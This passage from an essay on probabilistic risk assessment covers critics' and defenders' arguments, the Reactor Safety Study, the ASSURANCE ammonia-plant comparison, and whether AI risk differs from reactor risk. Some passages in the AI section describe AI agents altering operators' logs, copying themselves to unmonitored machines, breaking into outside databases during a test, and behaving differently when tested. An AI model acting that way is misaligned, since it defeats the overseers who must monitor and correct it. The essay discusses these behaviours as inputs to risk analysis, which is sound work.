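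She is right that adjectives can't be multiplied, but words can describe dependence between failures. Leveson's account of Bhopal traces five disabled safeguards to the same financial pressure without using any probabilities. With the formula, however, the analyst has to choose a value for β, since leaving it out of the calculation amounts to claiming that it is zero.

### Starting points and working parts

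The critics' second premise was that the analyst has to choose where an accident begins. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reply that every method requires such a choice. They were reviewing the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first comprehensive PRA. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible chains of events, so any analysis has to select a set small enough to study. The reviewers consider it incorrect to call the method fundamentally flawed, because it is "just an implementation of logic."

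This is true, but Leveson's complaint was about which piece people cut out. A better reply is that an analyst who suspects a shared cause can start the tree with that cause. PRAs already do this for earthquakes and floods, which can damage every component at once.

The third premise was that harm can occur when every component works as intended. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure to operate, where a system doesn't run, from a failure to function, where it runs but doesn't do its job. An air conditioner may run all day without cooling the control room, and a booster rocket may fire without enough thrust to reach orbit. Most PRAs model only failures to operate, which is reasonable for a system that has already shown it can do its job, or for a copy of one, but much less reasonable for a new design.

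Nuclear PRAs often include failures to function too. Analysts model how long operators and safety systems take to respond, whether steam will get into a pump and stop it moving water, and whether a valve can close against the pressure of an accident. They have to calculate temperatures, flows and pressures and compare them with what the equipment can handle, because a tree of yes-or-no branches isn't enough to model these failures.

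The same reply questions Crawford's tally of accidents, which attributes almost none of them to random hardware failure. In PRA, failures are "random" if a probability distribution can describe when they occur, even if each one has a cause. A pump that fails because a technician fitted the wrong seal still counts, so PRA can still apply to an accident whose report names a cause.

None of this would have helped much at Moerdijk. An analyst could have calculated whether the relief devices could cope with a runaway reaction, but everyone at the plant believed such a reaction was impossible. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003), one of the best-known defences of PRA, lists design errors and software failures among the problems that current assessments handle badly or not at all. Apostolakis credits analysts with not using the many available models that assign a failure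 rate to software on dubious assumptions. For now, he would leave these problems to testing and other traditional methods.

### A branch for bad management

The defenders concede nearly all of the fourth premise, which is about management. Vesely and colleagues agree that PRAs generally don't model management explicitly. Apostolakis says that nobody has found a measure of safety culture that predicts accidents, and doubts that PRAs will include it for a very long time, "if ever".

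The mathematics is easy, though. The rule that Paté-Cornell uses for dependent failures works just as well when one of the events is "the owner neglects the plant". The analyst works out the accident frequency for a neglected plant and for a well-run one, then weights each by how common such plants are. In the cooling example the two frequencies are 5 × 10⁻⁴ and, with the beta factor, 10⁻⁷ a year. If one plant in a hundred is neglected, the average is

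0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year,

and neglected plants account for about 98 per cent of it.

Nobody knows whether one plant in a hundred is neglected, but neglected plants account for most of the risk as long as they make up more than about one in 5,000. A regulator who doesn't know the exact share could therefore still conclude that inspecting maintenance matters more than buying better pumps. This is the best answer to Leveson's charge that analysts must either omit management or make up a figure. An invented figure can be useful if the conclusion holds across every plausible value. The weak point is the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which also came from guesses about how badly neglect affects the pumps, the cooling and the operators.

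### Measuring flaws in order to fix them

The fifth premise, Leveson's advice to fix flaws instead of measuring them, assumes that engineers already know which flaws their systems have. Apostolakis gives several cases in which engineers learned this from a PRA. In one, the US Army was building an incinerator for chemical weapons at Tooele, Utah. The PRA showed that most of the risk to workers came from one scenario, in which vapour from the chemical agents built up in an airlock leading to a furnace and caught fire. The plant was still under construction, so engineers added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could wait in the airlock.

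His other main example concerns the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units. A traditional review had listed 313 ways for them to fail and put 106 on a list of critical items, too many for an engineer to know where to start. An early PRA found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 per cent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and that two of the 20 were not on the critical list. The 99 per cent figure comes from the PRA's own calculation, so it doesn't prove that those 20 scenarios were the most dangerous. But the two missing from the list were a discovery, whatever their exact probabilities.

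Vesely and colleagues argue that the ranking of contributors is usually less uncertain than the total. But the ranking is robust only to errors that affect most of the tree alike. A scenario missing from the tree has no rank, and an overlooked shared cause can move a scenario from the bottom of the list to the top, as neglect did in the cooling example.

### When conditions change

The sixth premise was that past failure rates are a guide only while conditions stay stable. Vesely and colleagues accept this and draw two practical conclusions. The first is to report a range, because a single value is inadequate. They say the range often spans a factor of ten or more where knowledge is poor, even in a well-performed PRA.

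Their second conclusion is that if an assumption stops being true, the PRA no longer applies, and anyone who keeps using it is at fault. They call this "the fault of the application." The NRC checks that plants still match the assumptions in their assessments, and if a plant doesn't, somebody has to bring it back into line.

This argument is logically sound, since events outside a model's stated limits don't show that the model is wrong. But it makes the PRA's validity depend entirely on whoever checks that its assumptions still hold. An organisation that has stopped maintaining its equipment, as the one at Bhopal had, is unlikely to keep good track of its assumptions, so a PRA may become invalid at exactly the plants where the risk is rising.

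The remaining premise, the seventh, is that parts can interact in ways nobody can list in advance. Lewis and colleagues agree that no event tree can be mathematically complete. They ask only whether the missing scenarios are large enough to matter, which they define as at least doubling the total risk. In the three years since the Reactor Safety Study, nobody had found one that large. Some of the reviewers still had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up, and three years is a short time to wait for events that might occur once in thousands of reactor-years.

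### Informed by the numbers

Apostolakis argues that many of these objections matter less given how regulators use PRA. He insists that decisions are "risk-informed, not risk-based". The NRC and NASA treat a PRA as one input among several, and they keep nearly all their deterministic requirements, the safety rules that apply whatever the estimated probability. An error in the PRA therefore doesn't remove the other protections. He also denies that analysts care only about the final number, since in his experience good analysts are suspicious of very low probabilities.

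He adds that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does a PRA. A regulator still has to decide whether a reactor may run, and without an explicit estimate they will rely on an implicit one.

How reassuring this is depends on whether PRA is used to add safety requirements or to relax them. Apostolakis describes a familiar pattern in which an industry is sceptical of PRA at first, then uses it to find previously unrecognised ways a system could fail, and finally uses it to relax requirements that seem to contribute little to safety. The US nuclear industry took about 25 years to reach the last stage. If PRA tends to underestimate risk, as critics argue, this does little harm while engineers are only adding protections, but it is much more dangerous when they use PRA to justify removing them.

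Giving the numbers less weight can also make the analysis worse. In *My Favorite Complaints*, slides for an NRC conference, Apostolakis (2003) warned that PRA becomes less rigorous and its results more subjective when people describe it as "only an input". An analyst who expects other considerations to determine the decision has less reason to get the figures right.

### The Reactor Safety Study

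The defenders' best historical evidence comes from the NRC's 1975 study, usually called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. Sixty people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They used event trees and fault trees to analyse thousands of possible accidents at two reactors. No US commercial reactor had suffered a meltdown, so they had to calculate the probability of one from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves and from estimates of human error.

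The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and concluded that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody outside the plant. According to Apostolakis, both findings surprised nuclear engineers, who had expected meltdowns to be far rarer and always catastrophic. But the Executive Summary, which is the part most people read, emphasised how safe reactors were. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year, and compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

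After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, including earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis and colleagues spent a year on the review. They called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, because the study had errors in both directions. It gave operators no credit for improvising, which raised the figure, and handled common-cause failures badly, which lowered it. But they were certain that the uncertainty was larger than the factor of five the study claimed. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any PRA could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

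The worst calculation the reviewers found was of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to shut the reactor down, would all fail together. Each rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 10⁻¹². If the other two also failed in 1 per cent of the cases where one did (a beta factor of 0.01), it would be 10⁻⁶. The team had no good way to choose, so they took the geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times as much. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind".

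In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie 1979). The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but could estimate absolute probabilities only where they had adequate data. Crawford has a similar view of how the numbers can be used.

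The study's ranking of accidents soon looked much better than its estimate of the total risk. It had found that small leaks of coolant, human error and transients (ordinary disturbances that require a shutdown) contributed heavily to the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this. Six months later, all three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island.

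That was a success for PRA, since the warning was in print before the accident. The study hadn't predicted that particular accident, but a regulator who took its ranking seriously would have worried about the right things. The ranking also had a serious gap, because fire does not stand out in the study as an important cause of accidents. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once.

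The team added an analysis of the Browns Ferry fire before publication, but it contained a mistake. Four relief valves had failed five and a half hours into the fire. The analysts treated this failure time as random and calculated a 63 per cent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The valves had actually failed because they ran on compressed air and had used it up. Lewis and colleagues remark that, by the same reasoning, a car that ran out of petrol after 250 miles would have a fair chance of going 500 on the next tank.

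### Telling good assessments from bad ones

Defenders of PRA can rightly call the control rod and relief valve cases examples of bad PRA. But if they say this about every failure, the defence is empty unless someone can recognise a bad PRA before the accident. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) make this objection in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, even though they believe that PRA, done well, probably makes systems safer. Waiting for results doesn't help, because if an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without one are almost no evidence that it was right.

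Apostolakis relies on peer review and says nobody should use a PRA for decisions until independent experts have examined it. But reviewers need to know what to look for, so Rae and colleagues compiled 78 possible flaws and sorted them into a "maturity model" with four levels. To reach a level, an assessment must be free of all the flaws in the levels below.

| Level | Example of a flaw | Effect |
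|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | The report doesn't explain its methods | Nobody can check the work |
| 2. Invalid | The analyst ignores human error | Mistakes outweigh the real uncertainty |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | The analyst wrongly assumes independence | Mistakes are about as large as the real uncertainty |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | The choice of data is controversial | Competent experts can still disagree |

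They compared the list with nine published reviews of real assessments, including the Lewis review, and 76 of the 78 flaws appeared in at least one. People really make these mistakes, so a reviewer can look for them without waiting for an accident, which is much better than deciding afterwards that a failed PRA must have been a bad one.

The levels are less convincing. Rae and colleagues say that mishandled dependence is the most common flaw they see in probability calculations, and they once came across an estimate of 10⁻⁷² that came from assuming twelve bolts would fail independently. Yet they place this flaw at Level 3, where an assessment can supposedly still give a somewhat accurate picture. Leaving out organisational failures is a Level 2 flaw unless the report declares them outside its scope, so an analyst can avoid the penalty by disclosing the omission, without making the estimate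 any more complete.

The Reactor Safety Study is also an awkward case for the model. The York team's coding of the Lewis review includes Level 1 flaws, such as unclear methods and ambiguous conclusions, so the study, read strictly, belongs at the bottom of the scale. Yet it warned about small leaks and human error before Three Mile Island. A low rating is a good reason to distrust a PRA's total, but it would not have justified ignoring that warning. The York team also does not show that assessments at higher levels make better predictions. They describe the model as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and note that there is little evidence on how well expert reviewers catch mistakes.

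## Whether AI is an exception

Nearly all the examples in the dispute so far have been reactors, chemical plants, ships and weapons. Writers on AI have taken up the same arguments, and they disagree about whether AI changes anything. Some think PRA fails for AI in ways that it doesn't for reactors. Others think the same problems arise with any complicated technology, so whatever we conclude about PRA for reactors should apply to AI too.

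### The case for an exception

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that AI is an exception. They wrote it after a workshop with 22 specialists in AI, security and risk. They say that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear or aerospace system might fail, but that nobody can do this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

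People who consider AI an exception give three reasons. First, a general-purpose model can do an open-ended range of things, so it can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Second, its abilities improve quickly, and one improvement can suddenly change the probabilities in an existing assessment. Third, the harm depends heavily on people. A model that is good at finding software flaws does no damage until somebody uses it against a target, and then the damage depends on how well the target defends itself.

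They still want probabilistic models of AI risk, and they name the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as an inspiration. They consider AI an exception in the sense that PRA needs a lot of adapting before anyone can use it on AI.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that people can't even list the possible events with frontier AI, whereas in the situations the economist Frank Knight described, they can list the events but can't assign them probabilities. The paper compares frontier AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and have tests for it, so the main unknown is how often the drug causes it. Nobody can give a similar description of a biological weapon designed with an AI's help. Carpenter and colleagues write that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when the set of outcomes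 is this unclear.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a narrower claim about human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from the newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nobody has past cases or a theory from which to calculate the chance that AI wipes out humanity, so the published figures are guesses. When they reposted the essay there in October 2026, they added a preface saying that the problem is specific to forecasts of this kind. They think quantitative forecasting is generally good, and Narayanan advises a forecasting project.

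Another argument for treating AI as an exception is that an AI system can weaken every layer of the organisation that is meant to control it, including the people who assess its risk. Engineers, managers and regulators are supposed to keep a hazardous system within limits, and an AI agent might act against them in ways that a pump can't. With enough access, it could alter the logs its operators rely on, copy itself to an unmonitored computer, or help talk a legislature out of a safety law. If AI also takes over much of the research at the company that builds it, fewer employees will be around to notice and report problems.

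### The case that the problem is old

The contrast that Jackson and colleagues draw depends on too favorable a view of the older industries. Neither the engineers of the reactor at Moerdijk nor the designers of the DC-10's cargo door had bounded the ways their systems could fail. Leveson had already argued that ordinary engineered systems do not meet the assumptions behind PRA. Her book opens with a list of changes that are making safety engineering harder, including early versions of all three features that supposedly set AI apart.

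She says the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product used to be thirty years and had fallen to two or three, which leaves little time to test a design or learn from its accidents. Systems have become too complex for their designers to consider every possible state. People increasingly share control with automation, which leads to new kinds of mistakes, such as misjudging which mode the machine is in. She adds that people have often used a technology before they understood the science behind it. High-pressure steam engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, and their boilers exploded for decades before engineers understood why.

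Even the complaint that technology has outgrown existing methods is decades old. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the field of system safety to the 1950s, when aerospace engineers found they could no longer explain their accidents as chains of events or with the usual quantitative methods.

Software without AI has also defeated its designers' intentions. Leveson describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but the programmers had been told to make the software treat such signals as proof of a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. AI researchers call it "specification gaming" when a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Unlike the lander,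 a trained model can in effect search for a loophole, but a safety engineer would recognise the incomplete requirement in both cases.

An accident involving AI can look much like Bhopal. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reanalysed the crash using older theories of accidents. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Each time, it lost the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. A function meant to prevent false alarms then delayed any response by one second.

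By then a crash was unavoidable, and Uber's designers had not programmed the car to brake hard in that situation because they relied on the human operator. Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's system was on. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no system for checking that the remaining operator was paying attention, and no dedicated safety manager for its road tests.

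The classification problem is typical of AI, but most of what else went wrong is not. One organisation's decisions had removed or weakened several safeguards, and an analyst who multiplied their failure probabilities would have got a misleadingly low estimate of the risk. Still, a car on a regular test route operates in about as bounded a setting as any modern AI system, so the crash is weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

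A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal claims that new risks usually look more like old ones than people acknowledge. It discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, confined to a poorly secured test environment with their usual safeguards off, broke into outside databases, often using methods that human hackers have used for decades. The two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, and they base their claim mostly on years of arguing about nuclear power and climate change. The claim is also only about what is usually true, so AI could be an exception.

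The complaint about false precision also has a history. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) drew on twenty years of studying risk models as a safety consultant and concluded that every form of risk prediction distorts people's understanding and distracts them from well-reasoned arguments about safety.

| Objection | Earlier statement, not about AI | AI form |
|---|---|---|
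| Failures share causes | Leveson links the Titanic's speed, poor watch and missing lifeboats to overconfidence in the ship | Jackson and colleagues say most models treat correlated capabilities as independent |
| The list of scenarios is incomplete | Lewis and colleagues called mathematical completeness "conceptually impossible" in 1978 | Carpenter and colleagues say nobody can list the relevant events |
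| Old data don't fit new conditions | Crawford found that a device's excellent record told him little about a new use | Jackson and colleagues say new capabilities can suddenly shift the probabilities |
| People and organisations shape the risk | Leveson saw no effective way to include safety culture | Jackson and colleagues say the harm depends on users and deployment |
| There are too few past outcomes | Perrow thought the record of reactors too small for meaningful statistics | Narayanan and Kapoor say AI extinction has no reference class |
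| Numbers create false confidence | Miller says risk predictions distort understanding | Narayanan and Kapoor say guesses gain authority when people state them as probabilities |

### Scope, degree and kind

Someone who says that AI is or isn't different could be making any of three claims. The scope claim is that the objections to PRA hold beyond AI. The degree claim is that AI meets the premises of those objections more fully than other systems do. The kind claim is that AI meets some premise that nothing else meets.

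The table supports the scope claim but has no bearing on the degree claim, which could also be true. Showing that an objection applies to reactors doesn't refute it for AI. It only means that anyone who accepts PRA for reactors has to explain why the objection matters less there.

The degree claim looks right for at least some of the objections, such as the one about shared causes. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five uncertain inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models of AI risk treat all the pairs as independent. Suppose a cyber attack has four steps, and next year's AI has a one in ten chance of being able to do each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it will be able to do all four is one in 10,000. If a single underlying ability governs all four steps, the probability is one in ten, a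 thousand times higher.

This is the same mistake as with the two cooling pumps. Buying a different kind of pump could fix that one, but this one is harder to fix because the shared cause in this example is general ability, which AI developers are trying to build.

The claim that AI differs in kind is harder to defend. Carpenter and colleagues argue that mathematical probability requires events that somebody can describe, and that nobody can describe AI's worst harms. But Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row already solves the mathematical problem by putting all undescribed scenarios in a single category with its own probability. Analysts lack evidence about how large that probability is, for reactors as well as for AI.

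Some of what Carpenter and colleagues say also suggests that AI differs from other fields only in degree. They note that medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make the risks of drugs countable. If so, institutions build a list of possible harms over time, and the institutions for AI are very young. Their proposed remedy comes from terrorism insurance, where insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. A US government programme asks them to do this for imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday.

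The argument from control is a better candidate, but people have always interfered with the systems meant to restrain them. The managers at Bhopal raised the alarm threshold to match a tank that was too warm, companies lobby their regulators, and a terrorist can choose whichever target is unguarded. If the system under assessment includes its managers, as the critics of PRA have always insisted it should, this is an old problem. With AI, the equipment could interfere too, which is new. Whether that counts as a difference of kind depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. In practice, how often AI systems interfere and how good they are at it probably matter more.

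### Missing reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the most careful argument that the risk of extinction by AI cannot be calculated. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these works for this risk.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. A car insurer, for example, might use drivers in the same city. The right class is never obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility of Greece leaving the euro, which no country had ever done. He could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. They place events on a spectrum according to how well past experience predicts them. Past experience is a very good guide to a coin toss. For car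 accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. Past experience is a worse guide to political events, and worse still to extinction by AI.

They describe extinction by AI as "an event like no other" and then say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". Both can be true, because a difference of degree can be large enough to make an estimate useless, but they don't say how large it has to be. Their standard is partly political, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom on the basis of a probability should be able to explain where the number came from. They allow that, by this standard, a company could reasonably use an estimate that a legislature should not.

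The lack of a reference class for the whole accident doesn't rule out PRA, since the method exists partly for accidents that have never happened. The Reactor Safety Study could draw on records for the individual steps of a meltdown. Extinction by AI is a much harder case because its steps have no records either. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

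A good theory could make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and they understand the relation between size and frequency well enough to extrapolate to enormous ones. AI has no equivalent theory. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that although researchers can get a current AI system to behave deceptively, no model connects that result to a 15 per cent chance of extinction. Epidemiologists had such models for Covid, and could test them against actual deaths. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds little data or detailed theory for the worst AI risks.

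The argument about track records is sound, but it isn't specific to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scores higher. Under another, it would take about a trillion. A good record on everyday questions therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. They are right in their preface that the lack of past cases and of a theory sets extinction from AI apart from most forecasts, but the problem with track records affects every very small probability, including an engineer's estimate that the chance of core damage is one in 100,000 a year.

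They also point to how widely the estimates vary. In a 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the high end and a professional-level forecaster at the low end differed by at least a factor of 100. But a wide range doesn't by itself disqualify an estimate. The nuclear industry's estimate for check valves has an even wider range, but analysts can show how that range follows from the operating record.

If the estimates are this unreliable, they could be too low as well as too high. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on the original essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Someone who can't estimate the risk also can't confidently say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

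### If reactors, why not AI?

One reply to these objections is that AI regulators can use PRA because nuclear regulators already do. Nuclear-style criteria have reached the debate about AI. Speaking to NDTV in 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. But such a limit is only useful if somebody can estimate whether a system meets it.

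Spelled out, the argument from nuclear practice goes like this:

1. If the objection is sound, it rules out PRA for reactors.
2. PRA works for reactors.
3. So the objection is not sound, and PRA can work for AI.

Leveson would reject step 2. Regulators' use of a method shows that they find it helpful, not that its numbers are right. Anyone who already thinks nuclear PRA is unsound can accept step 1 and become more confident in the objection.

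Another option is to weaken the objection for both technologies, claiming that a PRA's total tends to be too low rather than that it is meaningless. An AI developer who accepted only this weaker claim could still use PRA to look for weak points, as nuclear engineers do, while distrusting the final figure.

Step 1 also fails if the degree claim is true, because an objection can be minor for one system and decisive for another. Failure rates go out of date in both fields, but a standby pump keeps the same job for years, while an AI developer may replace its product within months. Even if step 1 held, the conclusion would go too far, because answering one objection to using PRA on AI doesn't show that PRA works for AI.

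In the nuclear field, Lewis and colleagues recommended wider use of the method where analysts have adequate data, or enough technical expertise to supply credible probabilities. Where the data were inadequate, they said, analysts could still use the trees to work out how accidents might unfold. Analysts should then state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to quantify what can only be roughly bounded. An AI regulator who followed this precedent would draw the trees but omit many of the probabilities.

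Evidence that AI is an exception also would not show that PRA works for everything else. Reactors look well understood in Jackson and colleagues' contrast because they are compared with AI, which is less well understood.

### One system or the whole species

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "AI risk" to mean two different things. One is the chance that a particular deployed system causes a particular harm over a stated period. The other is the chance that AI, including systems that don't exist yet, eventually kills everyone.

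Uber's test programme belongs to the former group. Macrae reports that the company's 40 test cars in Tempe had driven the same circuit about 50,000 times and regularly met pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators. On the fatal trip, the operator was looking away from the road 34 per cent of the time. If two operators each looked away that often, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12 per cent of the time. Using one operator instead of two would therefore nearly triple the time when nobody was watching. One trip is too little data for a reliable estimate, and two bored colleagues would not look away independently, but an analyst could have improved the estimate by watching more of the recordings.

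Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab, a 10 per cent "p(doom)", or probability of doom, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk from a plane or a reactor. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, p(doom) is a degree of belief about something that can happen only once, while core damage frequency is an estimate of how often core damage would occur over many reactor-years. People compare the two numbers as if they meant the same thing.

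*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI with industrial engineering. Its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, writes that industrial engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their plants, while AI labs have benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. The author thinks traditional methods "mostly fail" for smarter-than-human AI, but still plots the risk of extinction on an industrial risk chart, using the median answer of 5 to 10 per cent from a 2023 survey of AI experts.

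The physicist Arthur Compton decided during the Manhattan Project that he would leave if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. Five per cent is about 17,000 times higher. The author concedes that the survey figure covers a whole field, whereas an industrial chart normally shows the annual risk from a particular operation. The comparison could still be useful, because the risk would remain above Compton's limit even if the survey figure were a thousand times too high. But that is true only if the experts' answers have some connection to the true risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

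Many AI risks fall between those of a test car and extinction. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay argues that AI safety work should focus more on them, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. Jackson and colleagues are mainly concerned with these risks, especially AI-assisted cyber attacks and weapons. Records exist for some steps in a cyber attack but for hardly any in a loss of control. A regulator could therefore accept a PRA of a self-driving car, treat one of AI-assisted hacking as a rough lower bound on the risk, and ignore p(doom), without being inconsistent.

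### What the answer depends on

Logic alone can't establish how large the difference between AI and older systems is. That depends on three matters of fact.

Whether AI is an exception depends partly on how accurate PRA has been in other fields. If its estimates for reactors and rockets have roughly matched the accidents that followed, the general objections are less damaging than the critics believe, and AI could still be an exception. If the estimates have been badly wrong even in those fields, PRA's estimates for AI deserve distrust whether or not AI is an exception.

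Jackson and colleagues' contrast assumes that engineers in the older industries can list most of what goes wrong. The larger the share of past accidents caused by unlisted scenarios, the smaller those industries' advantage over AI.

The last consideration is whether a system reacts to being assessed. A pump runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but the people who maintain it may work differently when they are watched. If AI models also behave differently under test, a problem once limited to the staff would apply to the equipment too, and a good test record would be much weaker evidence for a model than for a pump.

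## How accurate the numbers have been

A simple way to test a measuring method is to have several people measure the same thing. If seven surveyors report seven different heights for a mountain, we can tell that at least six are wrong without knowing the true height. European researchers have tested PRA this way since the 1980s. Comparing predictions with accidents is harder, because the worst accidents are rare, but nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle have long enough records for a rough check.

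### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from regulators, consultancies, universities and research institutes assessed the same ammonia storage plant for a European project called ASSURANCE. The plant stored the toxic gas in one large refrigerated tank and ten pressurised ones, and received it by ship, truck and pipeline. The organisers gave all the teams the same documents, arranged a site visit and shared the answers to everyone's questions, but each team used its own methods. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

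Six of the teams estimated how often each of eleven standard accidents would happen, while the seventh counted safety barriers instead. The highest estimate was about 150 times the lowest for the median accident, and more than 1,000 times the lowest for four of the eleven.

Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions about the equipment and had little to do with probability. One team assumed that a 10-inch pipe carried ammonia for 8,000 hours a year, while another assumed 20 hours for the same pipe. Their assumptions about its length ranged from 10 metres to 900. The organisers therefore set common values for these facts and asked every team to recalculate.

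| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Ship comes loose from its unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck comes loose from its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |

The median ratio fell to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as basically one to two orders of magnitude (factors of 10 to 100), with the truck's unloading arm as the only exception. But in their own figures, three other accidents still had ratios above 100, and the ratio for the truck's tank had gone up because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

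The unloading arm shows why it is hard to tell a bad estimate from a good one. One team expected this accident about once in 500 years, while the other five estimates ranged from once in about 170,000 years to once in nearly seven million. The outlying team had considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure databases covered only the first, so the team had to guess the rest, and its guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. But a driver could plausibly pull away too early, and nobody compared any of the six estimates with actual accidents, so the outlier could have been the closest.

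The teams also disagreed about the damage. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate from a ruptured ship's tank ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. In unfavourable weather, the distance at which the gas could still kill one person in a hundred was 65 metres according to one team and 10 kilometres according to two others. The teams also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some took it to mean that the entire contents escaped into the air at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would still hold the liquid.

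These differences could change a planning decision. Suppose a planner wants to keep homes out of the area where a resident's annual risk of death is above one in 100,000. One team estimated the average radius of that area at 125 metres, and another at 1,310 metres. For a limit of one in a million, the estimates ranged only from 820 to 1,676 metres. A planner could tolerate that twofold difference more easily than the much larger differences in the accident frequencies.

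### Checking the "three to four orders of magnitude"

In her lecture slides, Leveson cites two scientific evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, to support her claim that PRA is unreliable. She says both found differences by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. The later one is almost certainly ASSURANCE, because her article *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, which promotes her own method of hazard analysis, cites Lauridsen and colleagues as evidence of PRA's poor results.

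Her figure is right for the worst cases in ASSURANCE but not for the typical one. The teams' estimates differed by a factor of at least 1,000 for four of the eleven accidents in the first round, and for two after the teams agreed on the facts. A factor of 44 is still large, but how much it matters depends on the margin between the estimate and the limit. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that is allowed at most one dangerous failure per million flight hours and is estimated to have 0.8. An error of 25 per cent would be enough to make an unsafe system look acceptable.

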